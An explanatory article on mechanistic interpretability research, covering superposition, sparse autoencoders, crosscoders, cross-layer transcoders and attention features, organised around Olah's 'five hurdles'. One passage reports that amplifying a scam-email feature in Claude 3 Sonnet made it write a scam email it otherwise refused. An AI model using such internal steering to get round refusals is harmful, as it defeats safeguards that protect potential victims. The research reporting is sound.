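# Anthropic's "five hurdles" for circuit-level interpretability

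## What are the five hurdles, and what do they stand in the way of?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks by explaining, in terms a person can follow, how a trained network turns its input into its output. In July 2024, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a short note called "The Next Five Hurdles" in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's collection of informal research notes. The note lists five remaining obstacles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks: missing features, cross-layer superposition, attention superposition, interference weights, and "zooming out" from small parts to the whole model.

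### How a transformer processes text

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Anthropic's later work on circuits builds on the description of this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper treats the vector at each token position as a running total, which it calls the residual stream. The total starts as a fixed vector for the token, and every layer adds its output. For example, the vector at the token "bank" starts out the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, and the layers then add information from the surrounding words. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It does no processing itself, but all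 layers communicate through it.

Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) process each position separately.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. If x_i is the residual stream at position i, the head computes a score, x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, for each position j up to i, then converts the scores into weights A_ij that add up to one. This computation, the QK circuit, determines where the head takes information from. The head then adds the sum of A_ij W_O W_V x_j over all j to the residual stream at position i. The product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies.

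The best-known example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer models. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where names such as Dursley recur, these heads helped predict the rest of a name from its first piece. They also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help.

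MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Each neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries at one position and passes it through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had made so little progress in understanding them.

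### Features and superposition

Neurons do not correspond to individual concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We can infer little about the input from knowing that such a neuron is active.

One explanation is that the meaningful units are features rather than neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). In a classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

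A space has only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions. Superposition is the storing of more features than that, along directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them:

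h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When the features were often active, training produced a network that kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it produced networks that stored more than two. All five fit if their directions point to the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one direction also picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of each neighbor's value. This leakage is called interference. The two features farther away contribute negative amounts, which the ReLU sets to zero, and a negative bias b can cancel small positive leakage. Since sparse features seldom occur together, the remaining errors increase the loss by less than storing the extra features reduces it.

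The nonlinearity matters a great deal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), considers two sparse features that share a single dimension. As the features grow rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout loses at least half the variance of each.

Toy models show that superposition can happen. That large language models work this way is a hypothesis, although a productive one.

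### Sparse autoencoders

If the superposition hypothesis holds, each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set, and the task is to find that set. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), pointed out that this is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. Researchers can use the sparsity that makes superposition worthwhile for a network to separate the features again.

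The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder computes a value f_i for each feature, using a linear map and a ReLU. Its decoder rebuilds the activation vector x as a bias plus the sum of each f_i times a learned direction d_i. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, and so pushes most of the f_i to zero. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Bricken and colleagues used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, which were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

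Researchers did not yet know whether the method would work on a model that people used. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Features also affected the model's behavior. When the researchers forced a feature for scam emails to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. But up to 35% of the variance in the activations may have remained unexplained, since the researchers reported only that the reconstruction explained at least 65%.

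### Circuits and virtual weights

A list of features describes what a network represents, but not how it computes one thing from another. To explain the computation, researchers look for the circuits that carry it out, which are sets of features and the weights between them. *Zoom In*, an early study of circuits in a vision model, describes simple examples such as a dog-head detector that combines detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector that combines detectors for wheels and windows.

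A transformer usually stores no single number that connects two features, because the residual stream lies between them, so the connection has to be computed. Since layers read from the stream and add to it by linear maps, one can multiply an earlier layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights to get what Elhage and colleagues called virtual weights. For two individual features, the virtual weight depends on how well the direction the first one writes matches the direction the second one reads. The same multiplication can link a feature to the model's output. Bricken and colleagues used it to see which next tokens become more likely because of a feature that responds to Hebrew text.

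### Olah's note and the path it assumes

Olah wrote the note to take stock of the problems that remained. He recalled that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, followed by the difficulty of getting from understandable pieces to a whole large model, with attention superposition a distant third. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) likewise describes superposition as the team's focus and scalability as a further challenge. By July 2024, Olah judged that progress on superposition had been very significant, and he credited the three studies of sparse autoencoders described above and a fourth by Gao and colleagues.

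The note is informal. Its editors at Anthropic asked readers to treat the collection like the remarks of "a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting, and Olah presented the list as his personal view. Two months earlier, Templeton and colleagues had named all five obstacles among the limitations of their own work. Olah added an order by placing the obstacles along a path with three steps. Researchers first find the features, then work out the circuits that compute them, and finally turn these many small findings into a macroscopic picture of the model.

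### The five hurdles

Missing features get in the way of the first step. A dictionary of millions of features may still contain only a small part of what a model represents. In another note in the same collection, Olah observed that a dictionary of 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods, while Claude could answer questions about individual intersections there. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of the full set, and that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take more computing power than it had taken to train the model.

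Cross-layer superposition affects both the first and second steps. Training rewards good predictions regardless of which layers produce them, so the computation of one feature can be spread across several layers. An autoencoder that covers one layer's output then captures only part of that computation. Templeton and colleagues partly avoided this by working on the residual stream, which adds together the contributions of all earlier layers, but a feature that later layers help to build is still incomplete there. Even when the sum is complete, it does not show which layers computed the feature. Anthropic later developed crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries that span several layers, to deal with this.

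Attention superposition stands in the way of the second step. Templeton and colleagues expected many attentional features, meaning single patterns of moving information between tokens, to share attention heads in superposition, much as ordinary features share neurons. One pattern may be spread over several heads, and one head may take part in several unrelated patterns, even though an induction head appears to do only one job. If so, nobody can interpret the part of a circuit that passes information from one token to another.

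Interference weights also obstruct the second step, and would do so even if every feature were known. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that the pentagon network can also be seen as a very simple circuit, meant only to connect each feature to itself. Ideally, each feature's connection to itself would have a weight of one, and all other weights would be zero. The actual virtual weights, WᵀW, also include 0.31 between neighbors and −0.81 between features farther apart. These extra weights exist only because the features share dimensions. They affect the network's output but are useless or harmful to it, and anyone reading a circuit from a real model's weights would find them mixed in with the connections that matter. Olah and colleagues say that Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace influences on one prompt at a time, mainly to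 avoid interference weights.

Zooming out is the third step itself. Someone with a correct list of features and circuits could still fail to understand the model, because there would be too many of them. Elhage and colleagues had run into this even in transformers with only one attention layer and no MLP. They could write out everything a head does as a table over pairs of tokens, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has some 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind. The hope in *Interpretability Dreams* is that features and circuits form larger structures, comparable to organs in anatomy or regions in the brain, that people could study in place of the individual parts.

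Olah gave two reasons for optimism. The first was that these problems were relatively unexplored, so easy gains were at least plausible. This was truer of published research than of the team's own thinking, since Olah and colleagues date their concern about interference weights to before the 2022 toy-models paper. The second was that the hurdles do not block one another in the way that basic superposition had blocked nearly everything after it. Until researchers could separate features, they had little to build circuits from. With that obstacle reduced, they could work on the five problems in parallel. Olah thought they could also start on the final goal of understanding whole networks, which progress on any of the five would make easier. The problems are not fully independent, however. Templeton and colleagues wanted to study how MLP layers compute by using transcoders, sparse models that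 predict a layer's output from its input, but found them especially hard to reconcile with cross-layer superposition.

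## Can dictionary learning find every feature and show where it is computed?

### Missing features

Larger dictionaries contain more features, but in 2024 nobody knew how many were still missing. Olah made a rough estimate in Anthropic's July 2024 notes. The dictionary of 13 million features covered San Francisco neighborhoods, and Claude also had information about small coffee shops there. Olah reasoned that each neighborhood must contain at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If each of these has its own feature, a full dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion.

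Olah called these missing features a possible "dark matter" of neural networks, after the matter that astronomers can observe only through its influence. The rarest features may be the majority, though each matters little because it is seldom active. Some may be memorization features, which would also be numerous and extremely sparse. Dictionary learning has few examples of such features to learn from. Olah thought that features below some frequency might never be found unless dictionary learning became orders of magnitude more efficient, and he was very unsure whether anyone could achieve that.

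The estimate depends on each place having its own feature. A model could instead represent an intersection by activating the features for its two streets together, in which case counting places would overstate the number of features. Counting is also harder if some features are not single directions. In another note in the collection, Olah considers the days of the week. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, it may have one continuous feature instead of seven separate ones. Such a feature is like an infinite collection of directions, so no finite dictionary could list them all.

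Even when a concept has a feature, the feature may miss many instances of it. Researchers usually check a feature's specificity, which is how likely the concept is to be present when the feature is active. In the same Anthropic notes, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson tested sensitivity, which is how likely the feature is to be active when the concept is present. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to each of four concepts. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare for the test. The features for the other three did not fully match the concepts that researchers had associated with them. The notes also found some evidence that several features jointly represent a broad topic.

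### Why one feature may need several layers

Suppose a model has 100 layers and some computation needs only five steps. Training does not force each step into a single layer. If we leave out attention, the residual stream after two MLP layers is

x₂ = x₀ + MLP₁(x₀) + MLP₂(x₀ + MLP₁(x₀))

When an MLP makes little use of what the previous layer's MLP added, the two behave almost like a single MLP with twice as many neurons. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call such layers "almost parallel branches". They argue that a model with more layers than a circuit has steps could naturally split one step between adjacent layers.

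Single-layer autoencoders also duplicate features that persist across layers. Once a layer writes a feature to the residual stream, the feature can remain there for many layers, and a separate autoencoder at each layer will find it again. Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which two features are present throughout five layers and combine partway through to form a third. Separate autoencoders would produce 13 features with many connections between them, although only three distinct features exist.

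### Crosscoders

Their solution was the crosscoder, which uses one set of features for many layers. It computes the features from the activations a^l of all the layers together, and then uses them to rebuild each layer:

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l a^l + b_enc)

â^l = W_dec^l f + b_dec^l

Each feature has a single activation but a different decoder direction in every layer. Training minimizes

Σ_l ‖a^l − â^l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖W_dec,i^l‖

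where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The penalty adds up a feature's decoder lengths layer by layer, so a feature that writes equally strongly to nine layers costs nine times as much as one that writes to a single layer. This keeps the loss comparable with the total loss of separate autoencoders.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which means the layers contain a lot of redundant structure. It also took more computing power to train, about twice as much at large compute budgets to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was that it described the whole model at once with far fewer active features for a given reconstruction error.

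Most crosscoder features were strongest in one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. This fits cross-layer superposition, but Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that one layer could also compute a feature completely and the next could amplify it. They thought circuit analysis would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

Many features also changed direction from layer to layer while remaining strong. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues would have missed this, because it treated a feature as the same only if it kept the same direction. MLP layers may be a cause of these changes. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP layer and on that layer's output, many features appeared in both, but often along quite different directions, as if the MLP had copied them to a new direction without otherwise changing them.

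### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder that reads from every layer cannot show where a feature was computed. To trace circuits, researchers need features that depend only on earlier activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced transcoders in 2024 to replace a single MLP layer with a wider, sparser one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea across layers with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

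Every CLT feature belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream x^ℓ there:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The feature can then contribute to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer. To rebuild the MLP output y^ℓ, the CLT adds up the contributions of all features up to that layer:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

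All layers train together on the loss

Σ_ℓ ‖y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ)

Here W_dec,i^ℓ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at one, the penalty is roughly a count of active features.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

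Researchers can replace the MLPs with the CLT and run the resulting "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in half of the test cases. The test was fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, errors accumulate as each layer passes a slightly wrong result to the next.

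The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values, and at each layer and token position they add back the part of the MLP output that the CLT missed, so that the final output matches the original model's exactly. Each added part becomes an error node in the attribution graph, which shows how active features influence one another and the output. An error node can affect later features, but the graph doesn't show what produced it.

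Sometimes error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the origin of the refusal.

### How much of the computation do the features cover?

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features. The completeness score is the share of the direct inputs to nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node.

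On one prompt, a CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The gap in replacement is larger because a path fails if any of its steps goes through an error node. For instance, a path with five steps, each with a 10% chance of failure, would succeed 59% of the time. CLTs also shorten paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

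In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of choosing which features are active. They trained a CLT with each on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model from Alibaba. One used JumpReLU with a sparsity penalty. Per-Layer TopK kept the ten strongest features in every layer. Cross-Layer TopK kept the 360 strongest in the whole model and let training determine how to divide them among layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK also let the number of features vary between tokens in a training batch, and used fixed thresholds after training.

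| Rule | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK did best on every measure, though the differences are modest. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but came second on replacement, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. With JumpReLU, 41.2% of features were dead (they had stopped activating), compared with about 3% for the other rules. Even with Cross-Layer TopK, 38% of the influence passed through at least one error node.

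Adding features reduces unexplained variance slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced it by about 11%. They tested only a fourfold range of sizes, but if the trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

### Do CLTs follow the same route as the model?

A CLT can also reproduce the right outputs through the wrong steps, and neither score would reveal it. Suppose one layer computes B from A, and a later layer computes C from B. An early CLT feature that detects A can write both B and C directly. The reconstruction may be perfect, but the graph shows A causing C directly instead of through B.

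The training loss penalizes such shortcuts only lightly. The CLT penalty uses the length of a feature's joined decoder vector, and a feature that writes equally strongly to nine layers has a vector only three times as long as that of a feature that writes to one. The crosscoder's penalty would be nine times as large for the nine-layer feature. The CLT's tanh reduces the difference further, and the TopK rules limit only the number of active features, so they don't penalize writing to more layers.

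Ameisen and colleagues describe a likely case. They asked the 18-layer model to complete an analogy: Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what? With separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other over several layers. The CLT reduced this chain to a few early Copenhagen features. This makes the graph easier to read and lets researchers trace the computation even when one link in a chain is missing. But if the original model relies on the mutual strengthening, the CLT has left out part of the model's mechanism.

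The distribution of features in Qwen3-8B-Base would fit such shortcuts. Cross-Layer TopK kept an average of 14.36 features active in layer 16 but only 0.90 in the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues explain that features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the last layers' outputs. That could be a shortcut or an efficient description of features that persist across layers.

Ameisen and colleagues respond to this risk by treating graphs as hypotheses and testing them on the original model. When they suppressed a feature, the effects on other features agreed fairly well with the influence the graphs predicted (a rank correlation of 0.72). They also compared the effects of making the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further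 layers. These results give reasonable support to individual links, but a long chain of links still needs to be tested as a whole.

### Are neurons already interpretable?

All these methods assume that a model's neurons are poor units for understanding it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons are mostly good units, and that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and found some of that evidence with Olah.

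One influential example came from the image model InceptionV1, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The two researchers had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from this mixture. Cammarata now says that nothing does, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Cammarata also retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same. This made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely understandable. The smaller ones had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

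The figures for language models are less settled. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks that many apparently unrelated jobs develop from one another as a neuron grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and defines a single job. Cammarata presents the overall argument as a working hypothesis.

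Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that nearly copy a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. In Google's Gemma 3 models, these near-copies made up 5.9% of the late-layer dictionary at one billion parameters and 37.1% at 27 billion. Because they are active much more often than other features, they accounted for 57.9% of feature activations in the smaller model and 82.8% in the larger one. They were rare in early layers.

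The near-copies of neurons were also the most reliable features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With a million, only 22,000 did, and nearly half of those were near-copies. They also compared how small changes in the input affect the output of the transcoder and of the original MLP. On a scale where one is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the near-copies alone did just as well, and the remaining features scored only about 0.05. This is a problem for finding missing features by building larger dictionaries, since most of the added features may depend on the random starting values.

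Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

Dictionaries still have some advantages over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the selected transcoder feature was active on its phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but less so when the researchers included weaker ones. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings, while transcoder features combined neurons to isolate the color. The study covers only base models of up to 27 billion parameters without mixture-of-experts layers. Its evidence on CLTs is preliminary and comes from two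 small ones, in which features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less.

Interpretable neurons would not settle whether superposition exists, either. As Shi and colleagues explain, neurons can respond to several features even when the feature directions do not overlap, because those directions may not line up with individual neurons. Conversely, an MLP layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so even neurons that each respond to one feature must write to it along overlapping directions. Cammarata's evidence therefore challenges the use of dictionaries for MLP layers more than it challenges the idea of superposition in the residual stream.

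The results may also depend on the text that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous author testingthewaters, asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, since explanations matter most when the input is unfamiliar to the model. The post proposes tests on nonsense text, jailbreaks, system prompts and new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. It reports no results from such tests, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that neurons become harder to interpret on such text. But a method that works on ordinary prompts can fail on unusual text, as the CLT did on the scrambled malware request, where it was left with almost nothing except error nodes.

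## Can attention be broken into features?

CLTs and other dictionaries for MLP layers describe what a model does at one token position at a time. Attention heads carry the influence of features at one position to features at another. The third hurdle is that single heads may be the wrong units for understanding how this happens.

### Attentional features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a short text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", which is an example of induction. In the standard account, induction takes two attention heads. The first, in an earlier layer, attends from "Sally" to the previous token and records at "Sally" that this token was "Aunt". The second is an induction head. Its QK circuit matches the second "Aunt" to that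 record, so the head attends to "Sally". Its OV circuit then copies "Sally" to the current position, making "Sally" more likely to be predicted next.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* proposed attention superposition, which would make other jobs harder to assign to particular heads. For example, a layer with 12 heads might have 100 attentional features, each with its own mixture of heads.

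Several heads may share a job even when the layer has enough heads for all its jobs, and this can look like superposition. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) call such a job "distributed" and reserve "superposition" for layers that perform more computations than there are heads involved.

One head may also do several unrelated jobs without superposition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three. It attends from the end of a year to its beginning (from "776" to "1"), between the pieces of a long word, and from one line break to the previous one. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write each job's results in a different direction, and later layers can tell them apart. A neuron writes in only one direction, so a neuron with several meanings needs other neurons to separate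 them.

### Toy models

Anthropic's first toy model, in the May 2023 notes, was a small one-layer transformer that had to learn skip-trigrams, which are rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". All the rules shared the same earlier token, so another could be "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". One head cannot follow both rules by attending to the 0, because its OV circuit receives only the 0 and would copy the same information each time. When there were more rules than heads, the trained models encoded each rule in at least two heads, which looked like superposition.

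The task turned out to need only two heads, however many rules there were. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained that one head can attend to the current token and predict what would be right if 0 had appeared. The other attends to the 0 if there is one, and then adds nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction. Trained models did not divide the work this neatly, but Anthropic was no longer certain that superposition was the best description. An outside critic argued more broadly that when a computation spans several heads, the explanation may be that researchers have not understood the model's algorithm, rather than that the model contains more circuits than it has room for.

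In January 2024, Anthropic tried a more direct test. The researchers generated five true attentional features, each with an attention pattern A_i and OV weights W_i, and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with two heads. The model could learn only a matrix M, which mixed the five patterns into two and the five sets of OV weights into two. If X holds the residual stream at every position, the two heads together produce

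Σ_i Σ_j (MᵀM)_ij A_i X W_j

followed by a ReLU. Ideally, MᵀM would have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that each pattern moved only its own feature's information. Two heads cannot achieve this for five features, so some patterns also move information that belongs to others. The pentagon network had the same problem with WᵀW, and the five attentional features did arrange themselves in a strikingly similar geometry.

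Superposition appeared when the OV weights were sparse and tended not to appear when they were dense, probably because sparse features rarely write to the same outputs, so misplaced information does less harm. The experiment shows that attention superposition is possible, but not that it occurs in language models, because the researchers built in the five features and supplied their attention patterns.

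### Multitoken transcoders

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence in an 18-layer language model. Its main tool was the multitoken transcoder, a sparse, three-part model that predicts an attention layer's output from its input over a whole text.

An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder first computes a value f_i(s) for each feature i at each position s. An attention step then moves these values to other positions. Each feature has a "head loading vector", which is a list of weights c_ih for the heads h in the original layer. If A^h_ts is the attention that head h pays from position t to position s, the value that arrives at t is

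z_i(t) = Σ_s Σ_h c_ih A^h_ts f_i(s)

Finally, a decoder multiplies each feature's value by an output direction and adds the results. The transcoder learns how to combine the original attention patterns but does not produce patterns of its own. It also has one extra pattern, in which every position attends to itself, for features that do not move information.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

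The researchers also expected distinct families of features. A skip-trigram may need to move only one dimension of information, while copying may need to move many. Since each transcoder feature moves one dimension, copying should appear as a large group of features with similar head loadings, and a skip-trigram as a small group. Instead, group sizes varied smoothly, which suggests a continuum from narrow to broad copying.

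### Evidence for superposition in a real model

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually had two to four times as many active features (L0). Its features were also harder to interpret, and far more of them connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

The researchers called this a "moderate update" toward attention superposition. They gave the result weight because multitoken transcoders combine heads exactly as the January 2024 toy model does. They did not explain why the update was only moderate, but the test is indirect. It compares two imitations of a layer, and the more flexible one would probably do better even without superposition.

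There are at least three other possible causes. One is that many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which a single head's pattern cannot do because attention weights are never negative. Heads with several jobs could also produce the result. A feature tied to Haiku's three-job head would have all three kinds of attention, including the irrelevant ones, whereas combining that head with others could isolate one kind. This would explain why the single-head features connected unrelated tokens.

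The third possibility is that heads share jobs without superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues found good evidence of this in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, trained so that only a few matter on any input. In one attention layer, a query piece and a key piece together produced attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it strongly. The heads seemed to copy mostly different information from those tokens, perhaps because several heads can carry more information than one. Restricting such a job to a single head would damage the model even if the layer had unused heads.

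Jermyn and colleagues became more confident that superposition exists across both heads and layers. A year later, Anthropic's position was more cautious. Luger and colleagues still suspect that some attentional features span several heads, but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They want to find a behavior that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are studied together.

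The evidence for sharing across layers comes from value vectors, which hold the information that a head can copy from each position. Jermyn and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads, and a joint autoencoder on both. At the same error, the joint autoencoder had about half the combined L0 of the separate ones.

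The researchers considered this significant evidence that attention representations cross layers. But it doesn't necessarily mean that heads in the two layers work together. Heads compute value vectors from the residual stream, so the separate autoencoders may both encode the same persistent features, which alone could double their combined L0. Value vectors also contain no information about where a head attends.

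### Why does a model attend where it does?

Multitoken transcoders use the original attention patterns, so they cannot explain how those patterns form. In many tasks, the pattern is the most interesting part. To answer a multiple-choice question, for example, a model may attend to the correct option and copy its letter. Copying the letter is easy, so an explanation needs to show how the model finds the correct option.

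Jermyn and colleagues first tried to explain everything at once with an "attention replacement layer", which had many heads and learned to imitate an original layer, with a penalty that favored simple QK and OV circuits. Some of its heads performed induction or particular skip-trigrams, but the results were always messy. The layer was hard to scale to many heads, and the researchers had no clear measure for choosing among its possible designs. They thought the approach could probably work, but that it would not be easy.

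They then turned to the QK circuit alone, with a method called QK diagonalization. One encoder computes features q_i(t) from a head's query vectors, and another computes features k_i(s) from its key vectors. Each query feature interacts only with the key feature of the same number, so the attention score is

score(t, s) = Σ_i q_i(t) k_i(s)

A softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern, and training makes this pattern resemble the original. If this method worked, each pair of features would be one reason for a head to attend from t to s.

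The attempt to break attention into features worked only in part. In almost every version, around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more did not help. These features were usually interpretable and often quite sophisticated. One handled induction on surnames, and another handled induction on words for directions. But the researchers struggled to reproduce attention patterns accurately with a small number of active features. They suspected that pairs of one-dimensional features are too simple to describe how attention patterns form, and began to try features with more dimensions.

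### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues took a simpler route. They kept the original heads and used features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

Σ_i Σ_j a_i(t) a_j(s) v_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_j

Here a_i(t) is the activation of feature i at position t, and v_i is its direction. Other terms account for biases and the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Researchers can then list the feature pairs that raised or lowered the score most. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each link in an attribution graph. Researchers normally hold attention patterns fixed when they build these graphs.

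For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads seemed to search for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the most relevant heads, about 3–10% of all heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally." They had to change this many heads, probably because other heads start to attend when one stops.

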